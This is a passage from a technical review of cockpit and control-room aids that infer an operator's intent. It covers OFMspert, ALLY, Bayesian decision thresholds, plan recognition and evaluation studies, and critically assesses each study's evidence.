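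OPAL and OFMspert also treat an unexpected action differently. OPAL tries to match the action to an active script, a loosely ordered procedure, and then to the graph. If neither explains it, OPAL identifies the action as a possible error. OFMspert puts an unexpected action on the problems list and waits for more evidence.

Waiting is reasonable when the operator is looking through display pages, because the next command may reveal the purpose. It is a poor policy when a pilot lowers the landing gear at too high a speed. OPAL can warn sooner, but it will sometimes warn about a sensible action that its graph doesn't cover.

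When an action fits several goals, conditions on the plan-goal graph's links favour the goal an operator would normally pursue in that situation. OFMspert keeps all the links and tries to resolve the ambiguity later. An aid that has to choose a display immediately can't always wait for that.

### ALLY, an assistant that took orders

ACTIN's interpretations compared well with those of a human expert and with operators' own accounts, so Mitchell's group gave OFMspert the ability to control equipment and called this version ALLY. Its design drew on a case study of two experienced people running the simulated control room together. One supervised while the other assisted by taking over all or part of a function, watching for failures, and reminding the supervisor of unfinished work.

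ALLY had its own screen, with buttons that mostly matched the functions in the operator function model. Each button opened a menu that let the operator choose how much to delegate. For an unscheduled contact, the operator could have ALLY display the request, check the equipment schedules or work out whether to approve the request. ALLY could also send the answer, or send it and configure the equipment. An "Interrupt" button could stop ALLY during any task.

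ALLY carried out only the control tasks the operator delegated, but it used the model to offer the next step. If the operator asked for a replacement processor and ALLY found one, it offered to install it. The operator could accept the offer or install the processor personally.

ALLY provided two services without being asked. It continuously monitored the data arriving at the ends of each equipment network, traced problems and reported any component that appeared faulty. It left replacing the component to the operator unless told to do it. It also reminded the operator of overlooked requests to configure, reconfigure or release equipment, and offered to deal with them.

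If the operator declined, ALLY didn't repeat the reminder, because the operator might have left the job undone on purpose. Mitchell's group had reason to worry about nagging, because users in a preliminary study for an earlier Georgia Tech project had resented an aid that automatically recommended their next procedure. The researchers had to tone it down.

ALLY depended less than the Pilot's Associate on correctly inferring the operator's intentions. The operator used menus to tell ALLY what to do, and an overlooked request was enough to justify a reminder. A mistaken inference might lead to an unwanted offer, but the operator could refuse it.

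### Ten cadets and two kinds of assistant

Mitchell reports an experiment that compared ALLY with a trained human assistant. Ten undergraduate Air Force cadets at Georgia Tech ran the simulated control room with each. Every cadet completed 24 sessions of about 45 minutes:

| Stage | Sessions per cadet |
|---|---|
| Basic training on the simulation | 8 |
| Training with the human assistant | 3 |
| Measured sessions with the human assistant | 4 |
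| Training with ALLY | 5 |
| Measured sessions with ALLY | 4 |

Only two of the 16 performance measures differed significantly at the 0.10 level, and both favoured ALLY. Cadets with ALLY dealt faster with one type of software failure, in which the flow of data stopped, and gave more correct answers to requests for unscheduled contacts.

These two advantages are weak evidence that ALLY was better. Even if the assistants had been equally good, 16 tests at that level would have produced between one and two significant differences on average. The lack of a difference on the other 14 measures does not prove that the assistants were equal, especially with only ten cadets. The cadets also had more training with ALLY. Still, there was no sign that replacing the human assistant with software made the team much worse, a good result for a program of that time.

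Mitchell attributed ALLY's advantage on unscheduled requests to extra checking by the cadets. ALLY checked whether equipment would be free during one fixed period, so it missed contacts that would have become possible after another 30 seconds. It could also approve a contact that became impossible while the operator was getting ready. The cadets knew that ALLY made mistakes of this kind, so they regularly checked its answers.

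ALLY also raised false alarms about software failures and missed some real ones. Several cadets still found ways to work with it that caught failures sooner than they or ALLY could have alone. The cadets who did best with ALLY kept planning ahead themselves, because it couldn't anticipate conflicts in the schedule. They described ALLY as more efficient and the human assistant as more natural. Mitchell adds in *OFMspert* that users wanted more ways to hold a dialogue with the software and correct misunderstandings.

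The experiment can't show how much intent inference contributed. ALLY also monitored every data stream at once, which a person can't do, and the researchers didn't test a version with the same menus and monitoring but without ACTIN.

Mitchell's group built other aids on the same model. GT-MOCA displayed the expected activities from ACTIN for the operator to inspect, and added reminders. Callantine and colleagues report that GT-MOCA improved performance and that operators liked it. GT-VITA was a tutor for satellite controllers. Mitchell writes that evaluators judged that it cut training from three months to between 7 and 15 hours, and that NASA made it a required part of orientation. Inferring intent is probably easier in a tutor, because the tutor can choose the exercise and the student's task is already known.

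### Why the Boeing 727 was harder

OFMspert's designers wanted it to work in other domains, and Thurman, Chappell and Mitchell (1998) eventually described a domain-independent version in *An enhanced architecture for OFMspert*. Verfurth (1991) had already carried out the first test in aviation, described in *Modeling the pilots and constructing an intent inferencer for a boeing 727*, by applying the method to an airliner with conventional instruments and comparatively little automation.

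The model described in Govindaraj and Mitchell's *Operator Modeling in Commercial Aviation* covered flight from cruise to approach. The pilot flying managed the aircraft's course, its vertical profile and, during the approach, its configuration. The other pilot monitored the course, talked to air traffic control and helped configure the aircraft. The model omitted the flight engineer, who mainly monitored systems and ran checklists.

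In one flight towards Denver in a NASA simulator, the pilot announced the start of the descent from 31,000 feet. One second later he pulled the throttles back to idle, and three seconds after that he adjusted the knob that controlled the rate of descent. He was adjusting the aircraft's pitch to hold its speed, and OFMspert correctly linked the knob adjustment to the task of changing pitch or airspeed.

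Two expert pilots each reviewed 106 actions and found only nine incorrect links. They did this while watching ACTIN's display, so its interpretations may have influenced theirs. Even so, OFMspert seems to have explained the actions in its model fairly well.

Callantine and colleagues acknowledge that the project was less successful than they had expected because a finite-state model represented continuous navigation poorly. OFMspert also did not represent hand-flying.

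A satellite operator replaces a processor in a few distinct steps, with a clear beginning and end. A message that a processor has failed greatly narrows down what the operator will do next. A pilot flying by hand makes a stream of small corrections, each depending on how the aircraft responded to the last. The size and timing of a control movement matter, and there may be no event that separates one correction from the next. The pilot's main functions also stay active from cruise to landing, so knowing that a pilot is controlling the aircraft's course and altitude narrows down the pilot's next action very little.

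Engineers already had mathematical models of continuous control, which could describe how a pilot tracks a course when flying manually. Mitchell explains that her field had turned to other methods as computers took over this work and operators became supervisors. The 727 was an awkward case because its pilots did both manual control and supervision.

OFMspert also needed data that the aircraft couldn't provide digitally in real time. Mitchell concluded that inferring pilots' intentions was infeasible in aircraft with little automation, even though the inferences had been accurate.

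In the simulator recordings, flights in which the crew used the autopilot extensively were the easiest to model, because the pilots did much of their work by selecting values and pressing switches. Pilots of newer airliners could choose among many autoflight modes, settings that determine how the automation follows a path, altitude or speed, and a computer could read those choices directly. The group therefore built its next system, GT-CATS, for the Boeing 757/767.

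## Inferring intent with probabilities and with planners

The plan-goal graph could not rank two explanations whose conditions both held, and in the same situation OFMspert kept both and waited. Probabilities let an aid record that one explanation is, say, three times as likely as another. Cooper, Horvitz and Curry (1988) applied probabilities to pilots' goals in *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center.

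Cooper and colleagues' prototype tracked three competing goals over time. The phase of flight raised or lowered each goal's prior probability, which is how likely the goal was before the system considered any evidence. The prototype could then revise all three probabilities using the pilot's activity, conversations with air traffic control and radar findings. The researchers show two runs that differ only in two extra observations, made in adjacent time periods, and the resulting changes in the probabilities. They wanted to use the most probable goal to choose what the pilot's displays showed.

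These runs demonstrate the reasoning, but they don't measure how often the most probable goal matched a real pilot's goal. That depends on the numbers in the model, which engineers have to estimate from experts' judgements or from recordings.

Engineers also still have to list the goals. This kind of calculation divides 100% of the probability among the listed goals, so if the pilot is doing something else, the aid can assign a high probability to whichever listed goal fits least badly. An engineer can add a goal called "something else", but must then estimate how pilots behave when they pursue a goal nobody thought of.

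### Why one detection proves little

Bayes' rule tells an aid how far to change its mind when new evidence arrives:

P(goal given evidence) = P(evidence given goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose a helicopter crew intends to attack during 5% of the aid's checks. The aid detects the intention 90% of the time when it is present, and wrongly detects it 10% of the time when it is absent. In 1,000 checks, the crew intends to attack in 50, and the aid detects 45 of those. In the other 950 checks, it raises 95 false alarms. Only 45 of its 140 detections are correct, so after one detection the probability that the crew intends to attack is about 32%.

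False alarms outnumber correct detections because the crew seldom has the intention, so the probability after a detection is much lower than most people would guess for a detector that seems 90% accurate. Even if the detector caught the intention every time, that probability would rise only to about 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to about 83%.

A second detection also helps a lot if it is independent of the first. In this example, each detection multiplies the odds by nine because the aid is nine times as likely to detect the intention when it is present as when it is absent. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 9 to 19 after one detection and reach 81 to 19 after two, a probability of 81%. But detections are often not independent. If a hard turn to follow a valley sets off the detector, the same turn may well set it off again a second later, and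 the aid would be counting that turn twice.

The phase of flight matters for the same reason. If the mission plan and the crew's position raise the prior probability of an attack to 30%, one detection raises the probability to about 79%. Using such priors makes an aid more accurate when the crew follows the usual pattern, but slower to recognise an unusual decision.

### When the aid should act

Whether a probability of 32% or 81% is high enough to act on depends on what the aid will do. Horvitz derived a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read an email when the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

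The rule uses four utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is for the user. The aid either acts or waits, and the user either has the goal or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, then:

Expected utility of acting = *p* × u(act, goal present) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, goal absent)

Expected utility of waiting = *p* × u(wait, goal present) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, goal absent)

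The aid should act when the first total is larger. Call the difference between acting and waiting when the goal is present the *gain*, and the difference between waiting and acting when it is absent the *loss*. Setting the two totals equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

Threshold = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If a wrong takeover does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. After the aid has detected the crew's intention once, the probability of that intention is 32%, so the aid should not take over. After two independent detections, the probability is 81%, just above the threshold.

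How probable an inferred intent must be before an aid acts on it depends on the harm of acting wrongly and the benefit of acting correctly. If showing the wrong page does about as much harm as showing the right one does good, the aid can change the display whenever its inference is more than 50% likely to be right. A false warning about the landing gear is a nuisance, while a correct one can save the aircraft. If the benefit of a correct warning is 20 times the harm of a false one, the aid should give the warning even when the probability that the pilot has forgotten the gear is only 5%. A single cut-off for every function would therefore make the aid either withhold useful warnings or take control too readily.

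Horvitz also considered asking the user. Asking is usually less useful than doing the right thing immediately, but much less harmful than doing the wrong thing. Only the differences from waiting matter, so waiting can count as zero:

| What the aid does | Crew has the goal | Crew doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Takes over | 1 | −4 |

With these illustrative values, the aid should wait below 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and take over above 95%. It should therefore ask at both 32% and 81%, although at 81% it would take over if its only alternative were to wait.

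A question does more harm when the pilot is under fire. If asking has a value of only 0.4 when the crew has the goal and −0.5 when it doesn't, the aid should ask only when the probability that the crew has the goal is between about 56% and 85%. At 32%, it should now say nothing.

The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers it. A pilot in combat is both concentrating and in a hurry, so whether a designer should raise or lower the threshold depends on the task, not on stress alone.

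LookOut let users set the utilities or just the two thresholds. It could also do less when its inference was uncertain. If it couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a cockpit aid could add threat symbols to a map without removing the navigation symbols, so that a wrong guess would do less harm.

All this depends on accurate probabilities. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If far fewer than half of a user's messages concern meetings, a program trained this way can overestimate the chance that the next one does, unless someone corrects for the difference. LookOut kept learning from each user's own email, which should have helped. The problem is harder for cockpit designers, because they often train and test recognisers on tasks that occur equally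 often in the experiment but not in flight.

### Planning in reverse

Inferring intent with probabilities still requires specifying which actions point to which goals. Plan recognition as planning gets that connection from a planner, a program that works out how to reach a goal. Engineers describe what each action does, what it costs and when it is possible. *Planning and Plan Recognition* (Geffner, 2011) defines a plan as a sequence of possible actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, and an optimal plan as one with the lowest total cost.

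To recognise a plan, the aid measures how far out of their way the observed actions would take a pilot with each candidate goal. It runs the planner twice for each goal. The first run finds the best plan with no restrictions, and the second finds the best plan that includes the observed actions. If the second plan is no worse than the first, the actions fit the goal. If it is much worse, the pilot is probably trying to do something else.

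The course slides *Plan Recognition* explain how to make an ordinary planner do this. For each observed action, the programmer adds a copy that also marks the action as observed. The programmer then adds all these marks to the goal, so any plan that reaches the goal must include every observed action.

Suppose a helicopter turns into an eastern valley, and the crew may be heading for a reconnaissance area or a landing site. The planner gives these flying times:

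| Possible goal | Best plan | Best plan that includes the turn | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance area | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Landing site | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | None |

The turn makes sense if the crew is going to the landing site, but it adds six minutes to the trip to the reconnaissance area. An aid that chose the goal with the shorter remaining plan would wrongly pick the reconnaissance area, because it is still closer.

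Bayes' rule can then combine the extra flight time with the prior probability of each destination. Suppose the mission plan made the reconnaissance area 95% likely, and that each extra minute halves the probability that a crew would fly that way. The six-minute detour divides the odds of the reconnaissance area by 64. This one turn raises the probability of the landing site from 5% to about 77%, which is still below an 80% threshold for a takeover.

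Comparing costs also deals with a weakness of matching a pilot's actions to a single stored plan. The pilot may reach the goal in a way that differs from the planner's but is equally good. Two routes of the same length have the same cost, so it doesn't matter which one the pilot flies.

This method infers what a pilot is doing from what he ought to do. The same approach caused trouble in the rule for recognising low-thrust landings. It is safer here because the planner only works out how someone would sensibly pursue each goal on the list, and doesn't choose the goal. The aid still assumes that the pilot is fairly efficient and that the planner penalises the same things he tries to avoid. If he takes a longer route because he has seen tracer fire that the sensors missed, the aid will count the detour as evidence that he is going somewhere else.

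Computing time can also be a problem. With 50 possible goals, the simple version needs 100 planning runs, and it may have to repeat them after the pilot's next action.

Planners may also help with hand-flying, which OFMspert did not represent. *Behaviour Recognition with Kinodynamic Planning Over Continuous Domains* applies planning to continuous flight and defines a behaviour by the cost function that a pilot seems to be minimising. The recogniser looks for the cost function that best explains the aircraft's path. It could distinguish between five manoeuvres in simulated air combat, although a manoeuvre is only part of a pilot's intention.

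### A helicopter crew that doesn't know everything

Ordinary planning treats the state of the world as known. But a helicopter crew often doesn't know where the enemy is, and may fly behind a ridge just to look. If the aid's model assumes the crew already knows this, the detour looks like a waste of fuel.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent such a detour. It models decisions in which actions have uncertain results and the person deciding can't see the full state of the world. The person has beliefs about which states are likely and updates them after each new observation. The best action may be one that takes extra time but provides useful information.

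Ramírez and Geffner (2011) extended plan recognition as planning to these models. The observer and the pilot share a POMDP, except that only the pilot knows the goal. A planner solves the problem for each possible goal, and the observer assigns each goal a probability by comparing the pilot's actions with what someone who had that goal would be likely to do.

The pilot and the aid often don't share the same model of the world, although it is convenient to assume they do. A pilot who has heard something on the radio or misread an instrument isn't acting on the aid's model. The aid could then infer the wrong goal from behaviour that makes sense given what the pilot believes.

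Künzel and Schulte's *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* applies POMDPs to helicopter missions. The system would build each plan the pilot might be following as a sequence of decisions, accounting for uncertainty about the mission and the surroundings.

In 2023 the design was still a first concept. Künzel and Schulte had not yet developed the assistant's functions or tested them with people in a cockpit simulator, so the design did not show that the method infers pilots' intent correctly. They continued the work for tactical missions in *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2024).

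An aid can also take actions to help it learn the person's goal. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (2024) discusses this for a robot working with a person, and calls it active goal recognition. In a cockpit, the most obvious such action is asking the pilot a question. An aid that uses a POMDP could weigh what it would learn from the answer against the interruption, instead of asking whenever a probability falls within a fixed band.

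### An assistant for amateur pilots

Work at the Bundeswehr University Munich on ultralight aircraft, which often have a single amateur pilot and little automation, has gone further. *FRICO* (Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam, 2023) describes an assistant that plans routes, gives instructions for cockpit tasks and tries to recognise which task the pilot is performing.

FRICO uses a hierarchical task network, which describes how to break a large task into smaller ones until only actions remain. The designers built theirs partly from aircraft manuals. The recognition works like this:

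1. An eye tracker records where the pilot looks. The assistant also receives the positions of the throttle and yoke, and registers the pilot's use of its own screen.
2. A module combines these signals to estimate what the pilot is doing, such as maintaining airspeed.
3. The assistant treats the detected actions as part of a plan that it has yet to identify.
4. A hierarchical planner finds the shortest plan that accounts for those actions.
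5. The larger task that this plan carries out, such as preparing to land, is the inferred intention.

The module in the second step uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that can assign some support to a group of explanations as a whole. A glance at the airspeed indicator, for instance, can support "maintaining speed or slowing down" without favouring either. This is useful because a glance rarely has only one possible purpose.

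Choosing the shortest plan can create false certainty, because several procedures may begin with the same two actions and the shortest isn't necessarily the most likely. *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation* (Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues, 2023) therefore attaches a belief value to each recognised plan, reflecting that the assistant can only estimate what the pilot did. An aid could act only when this value passes a threshold, but its designers would first need evidence that plans with a value of 80% are correct about 80% of the time.

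Jamakatel and colleagues tested the method on human-in-the-loop flight data. They found it fast enough to run in real time and "reliable enough" to give the assistant an understanding of the context. It may not be reliable enough for other purposes, because an assistant that uses the inferred plan to choose which advice to show can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable if it moved the controls.

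The hierarchy makes the search more manageable and the result easier to explain, since the assistant can show which larger task an action belongs to. It also brings back part of the old problem, because although the planner can combine procedures in ways that nobody wrote down, it can't recognise an improvised method that the network can't construct. Amateurs may also fly inefficiently or skip steps, which makes the shortest sensible plan a poorer guide to their intent.

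### Learning from recordings

Another approach is to learn from examples how actions relate to intentions. The European project A-PiMod used a hidden Markov model, which treats the pilot's task as something the computer can't observe but can infer from a sequence of cockpit actions. The model learned from recordings how often one task follows another and which actions usually occur during each task.

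Six professional airline crews flew descents and approaches in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center, with the autopilot on. An expert marked when the crews were performing each of eight tasks, such as setting the flaps or changing altitude. One of the eight, "monitor", meant that the crew wasn't doing any of the others. The researchers trained the model on six recordings and tested it on two more.

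The model disagreed with the expert at 0.69% of the data points. Much of the test consisted of monitoring, so a program that always output "monitor" could have scored well. The researchers therefore recalculated the error without the monitoring periods, and it fell to 0.39%. The model was thus more likely to mistake monitoring for a task than to misidentify a task under way.

These are excellent results for a fairly easy problem. The model had to recognise that a pilot moving the flap lever was setting the flaps, but it didn't have to infer why. The researchers acknowledged that their data were highly predictable and that accuracy might fall when they added more complex tasks. The model also recognised tasks slightly later than the expert did, perhaps because the expert could see a pilot reaching for a control. A short delay matters little in a record of the flight, but it makes an aid less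 useful if the aid is supposed to prepare a display before the pilot needs it.

Other researchers have tried to recognise manoeuvres from the aircraft's movement. *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft* uses a hidden Markov model to find which sequence of manoeuvres and steady flight conditions from a library best explains a flight path. Its tests included computer-generated paths and paths flown by people. The human-flown paths are the harder test because they follow the library less closely.

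*Analysis of Single-Pilot Intention Modeling in Commercial Aviation* uses a neural network that processes a sequence of actions in both directions. The intent labels come from an expert's experience, so a network trained on them will reproduce the expert's mistakes about what the pilot meant.

### Forty-six buttons and five tasks

Aviation researchers often have too few labelled recordings to train a large model. In *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model*, Mao, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided most of the training by comparing a pilot's actions with standard sequences for five tasks: identifying threats, avoiding bad weather, checking the route and fuel, landing in poor visibility, and coordinating radio communications.

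The model scored each task on three measures and chose the task with the highest weighted total. The measures were how many of the observed actions were unique to that task (weight 0.4), how well their order matched the task's standard sequence (0.2), and how much of that sequence they covered (0.4).

Ten graduate students with flight simulation experience clicked on a screen that showed 46 cockpit controls and the task to perform. They produced 450 sequences, split equally among three conditions: performing a fragment of seven to nine steps, adding actions that didn't belong, or changing the order in a way that still made sense.

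| Method | All sequences | Fragments | Added actions | Changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 88.9% | 78.7% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Support vector machine | 76.9% | 69.3% | 82.7% | 78.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 22.4% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The result for fragments is the most relevant to a cockpit aid, which has to infer the task before the pilot has finished it. The weighted score also performed worst on fragments. The standard sequences for avoiding weather and identifying threats were 68% similar, and Mao and colleagues note that a short fragment can fit more than one task.

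The order of button presses added little for these five tasks. Coverage, which depends on the buttons participants pressed but not on when they pressed them, identified 87.8% of the sequences on its own, only about one percentage point less than the full score.

The comparison with the other methods is weak. Random guessing among five equally common tasks would be right 20% of the time, so the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a sequence by finding similar examples, had learned almost nothing and was easy to beat. The support vector machine, which learns boundaries between categories, is a better comparison, but Mao and colleagues say they evaluated all the models on the same training dataset. They also chose the weights by searching for the best-performing combination, so accuracy on new pilots could be lower.

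More important, the participants followed instructions based on the same standard sequences that the model used for comparison, so they didn't form the intentions it was meant to infer. They didn't change their minds, pursue two tasks at once or attempt a sixth task, and the model had no "none of these" option. The experiment shows that the method can identify a known procedure even when some steps are missing, added or rearranged. Mao and colleagues call for more varied data and tests in better simulators or real aircraft.

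### What the pilot is looking at

Eye tracking can provide evidence of intent before the pilot touches anything. FRICO uses it to infer actions, and *Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface* (Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to adapt an interface to the pilot. But a pilot may look at the fuel gauge to plan a diversion, as part of a routine scan, or because a light came on. Gaze is therefore more direct evidence of a pilot's attention than of the pilot's goal.

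Combining sensors doesn't necessarily produce a coherent account of what the pilot is doing, either. *Clustering to Determine Interconnected Activities in Supervisory Control Tasks of Pilots* reports that an earlier method, which used evidential reasoning as FRICO does to detect actions, broke the pilot's work into many short, scattered tasks. The researchers tried to group these fragments into longer activities with k-means clustering, which sorts data points by similarity, and tested this with 11 participants in a fast-jet simulator.

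They compared the groups with the activities participants reported, and concluded that clustering may not be an effective way to determine a pilot's activity for an adaptive assistant. That is a problem for planners too, because a planner given a broken-up list of actions has to account for the sensor system's mistakes as well as the pilot's behaviour.

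## Checking the inference against operators' own accounts

The fast-jet clustering study compared its results with what participants said they had been doing, because nobody can observe an intention directly. A sensor can show that the landing gear is down but not why the pilot lowered it. Rouse and Hammer point out that engineers can measure physical quantities but can learn what pilots are trying to do only from people's experience and interpretations.

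Researchers can't observe an intention directly, so they have to check an inferred one against a substitute. An expert can study a record of the operator's actions and judge what they were for, but the expert is also inferring the answer, often from the same evidence as the computer. Operators can explain their own actions, but they may not remember their reasons or may never have had clear ones. Researchers can also wait to see what the operator does next. A pilot who raises the gear, climbs and circles back to the runway was probably going around. But he may have changed his mind after the aid made its inference, and if the aid had already changed his displays, it may have influenced what he did.

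Engineers can check the rules for contradictions and for goals that no chain of rules could reach. Rouse and Hammer consider these checks necessary but insufficient, because consistent rules can still lead to wrong inferences about what pilots intend. They also doubt that flight tests would reveal every problem, since the people who design the tests are unlikely to include situations they don't know about.

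### OFMspert's two validation studies

Patricia Jones, who had helped build OFMspert, evaluated its interpretations in the simulated satellite control room for her master's thesis at Georgia Tech. For every action, the researchers compared OFMspert's interpretation of which tasks the action supported with a person's interpretation.

In one study, an expert on the control room analysed log files from ten operators who had taken part in earlier experiments, using the last three sessions from each. The logs recorded every action, every equipment failure and which spacecraft were in contact at the time.

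The other study used the operators' own explanations. Two people each had five training sessions and then ran the control room for seven more, saying aloud why they performed each action. When they gave no reason, the experimenter sometimes asked "Why?" Mitchell describes how the experimenter then identified intentions from the transcripts. The easiest cases were direct statements, such as when an operator said they wanted a page to find something out. If an operator announced an intention immediately before or after typing a command, the experimenter matched the two. In less clear cases, the experimenter looked at what information the operator used after the action.

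Mitchell (1989), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Distributed Supervisory Control Tasks*, gives the average agreement for each type of action:

| Action | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with operators' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Configure equipment for a contact | 100% | 100% |
| Release equipment | 97.1% | 100% |
| Answer a request for a contact | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Replace a component | 75.3% | 94.8% |
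| Reconfigure after a scheduling failure | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Open the main data-flow page | 96.3% | 70.2% |
| Open a data-flow page for the ends of the network | 100% | 76.5% |
| Open a data-flow page for the middle of the network | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| Open a spacecraft's schedule | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Open the control centre's schedule | 50.3% | 75.5% |
| Open an equipment schedule | 21.8% | 90.3% |
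| Open the "events" page | 17.7% | 53.9% |
| Open the "pending" page | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Mitchell's 1990 report swaps these two sets of percentages between the studies. The counts for individual operators in the 1989 report support the labels in the table. For example, OFMspert matched one operator's explanation for 30 of 42 requests for the main data-flow page and the other operator's for 40 of 58. Those two rates average 70.2%.

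Some of the percentages come from very few actions. The 33.3% for the "pending" page averages four matches out of six for one operator and none out of three for the other. The tables also mark a match as significantly good if agreement was reliably above 50%, which is a low standard for commands that usually have only one sensible purpose. A simple program that always gave each action its most common explanation would be a tougher comparison.

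OFMspert did best on commands that configured or released equipment. These commands are very important to the control room, but they require the least inference from an aid. When an operator releases a spacecraft's equipment after receiving a message to do so, there is little doubt about the reason.

The expert agreed with OFMspert about the main data-flow page much more often than the two operators did. One possible reason is that the expert and the program both worked from recorded actions and events, so the same page request during the same contact could easily lead both to the same wrong conclusion. An operator would know if they had opened the page for some other reason. But the two studies used different operators, whose behaviour may also have differed.

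OFMspert links an action to every current task the action might support, which also makes "agreement" harder to interpret. In one example, the operator opens the main data-flow page after a recorder has failed. OFMspert links the request to checking the data from two spacecraft and to finding out how long the contact with the failed recorder will last. If the operator wanted only the last of these, OFMspert has inferred the right reason and two wrong ones. Counting any overlap as a match would ignore the wrong reasons, while requiring identical answers would give no credit for the right one.

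### Why browsing was hard to read

Mitchell attributes many of the mismatches to planning and browsing, which OFMspert left out. When operators opened pages to prepare for something that hadn't happened yet, OFMspert usually had no task to link the request to.

In the project's own example, a recorder fails, and OFMspert predicts that the operator will look for an unscheduled recorder. When the operator opens another recorder's schedule, OFMspert correctly links the request to the replacement. The operator then opens the schedule for a communications line. No line has failed and no current task needs one, so OFMspert leaves the request unexplained. The operator might be planning for a later contact, checking a suspicion or just looking around.

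OFMspert interpreted browsing less reliably than commands, which also limits how useful its inferences can be. An operator opens a schedule while still working out what to do, when the right information would help more. By the time the operator types a command to replace a processor, most of the decision is over and help is less likely to change it.

The results for equipment schedules are puzzling, because agreement was 21.8% with the expert and 90.3% with the operators. The two operators may have browsed less than the ten in the other study, perhaps because talking took up time they would have spent looking ahead. The instructions may also have encouraged them to find a definite purpose for every action. A person who opens a schedule out of habit can easily say, when asked why, that they were looking for a spare processor. That answer would make the action seem more purposeful than it was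 and raise agreement with a program that always looks for a current task.

Mitchell defends spoken reports as data like any other, and thinks they may even be preferable because they contain so much information. Operators who speak during the task have less time to forget than those interviewed afterwards. The operators in this study also gave their own reasons instead of approving OFMspert's, whereas the pilots who reviewed the Boeing 727 version could see its interpretations as they judged them. Still, operators answered "Why?" after acting, and the experimenter had to interpret some of the answers.

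### Questioning a pilot about the Pilot's Associate

Rouse and Hammer used a different method on the Pilot's Associate. They looked for displays that a pilot disagreed with and tried to trace each disagreement to its cause. The pilot was retired from the US Air Force, had 5,000 hours in military aircraft, and knew the mission, the displays and the aid very well.

The pilot watched a recorded mission in the programme's demonstration simulator, in which four advanced fighters escorted eight F-15E fighter-bombers to an enemy airbase. A live run would have been several times slower than real time, so the simulator replayed stored messages between its computers, timed to show how the aid would look in real time. The pilot couldn't change anything, but he commented on what the screens showed and pointed out errors. The experimenter asked him about displays that looked doubtful.

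Their tracing method treats the pilot's judgement as correct. Suppose he wants a map seen from above, but the screen shows a side view. The evaluator first finds the information requirement that produced the side view, and then the plan that called for that information. If the pilot agrees that the plan should be active, the link between the plan and the information is faulty, and an engineer should delete it. If he says the plan shouldn't be active, the evaluator follows the links back towards the pilot's original action until reaching the rule that wrongly activated the plan. The same search can explain why a plan wasn't activated when it should have been.

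Before comparing the inference with the pilot's account, the evaluator has to check that a term means the same thing to the pilot as it does in the graph. If the meanings don't match, the evaluator asks the pilot what they would expect to see on the screen and how it should change with the aircraft's sensor readings.

Rouse and Hammer counted 22 problems in a 37-minute scenario, although several were repeats. These were some of them:

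| What the pilot noticed | Cause |
|---|---|
| The aid announced routine actions, such as tuning a radio | It had no model for deciding whether the pilot needed to know |
| Dots showed where friendly aircraft had been, cluttering the screen | The software turned them on at the start and then controlled them only for threats |
| A view of the airspace left out some of the friendly aircraft | Engineers had no way to specify that a plan required their positions |
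| Missile sites appeared without labels giving their type | The aid labelled a site only if it became active or the aircraft passed fairly close |
| Two displays swapped places and distracted him | Nobody had modelled how a sudden change affects peripheral vision |
| A threat at the edge of the screen was partly cut off | The software assumed that the usable screen was slightly larger than it was |
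| The map suddenly zoomed out to 200 nautical miles | There were no threats nearby, so the aid chose the maximum range |

Most of these faults concern what the aid displayed, not what it inferred about the pilot's intent. Rouse and Hammer explicitly blame the intent interpreter in only one case. The aid had proposed an "LO cell formation", a name the pilot didn't recognise. LO stands for "low observable", and the name probably referred to two aircraft flying so close together that they look like one on radar. But the program's internal name referred to a formation in which heavy aircraft follow each other through bad weather, several miles apart. The interpreter had also failed to identify the formation the pilot and his wingman were already flying.

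An aid can also choose a bad display even if it correctly identifies what the pilot is doing. In one case, a radar-homing enemy missile was approaching while the pilot's own missile was on its way to a target. The centre screen zoomed in on the incoming missile, hiding the attack and the status of his own missile. He could defeat the enemy missile by turning off his radar, but he had to wait until his own missile could guide itself. The software treated attack and defence separately, so recognising both plans wouldn't have made it show both missiles.

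Only the error about the edge of the screen came from a wrong number, which surprised Rouse and Hammer because the knowledge base contained thousands of adjustable details. They most often diagnosed a missing input, doing so six times. They also found that designers had often added a function without adding a decision about when to use it. For example, the team had carefully considered when the automation should take over a task, but not when it should announce that it had done so.

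These omissions also explain why Rouse and Hammer hardly used their tracing method. It can find a bad link in the graph, but many of the problems involved something the graph couldn't express. When the pilot wanted to see the friendly aircraft, the search ended almost immediately because there was no requirement for their positions and no way to write one. The planners also tended to mask the interpreter's errors, which left less to trace.

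### Why agreement is weak evidence

Rouse and Hammer distinguish between a pilot's reactions to suggestions that follow from the graph and to suggestions that contradict it:

| Suggestion | Pilot agrees | Pilot disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the graph | Weak support for the graph | Strong evidence against it |
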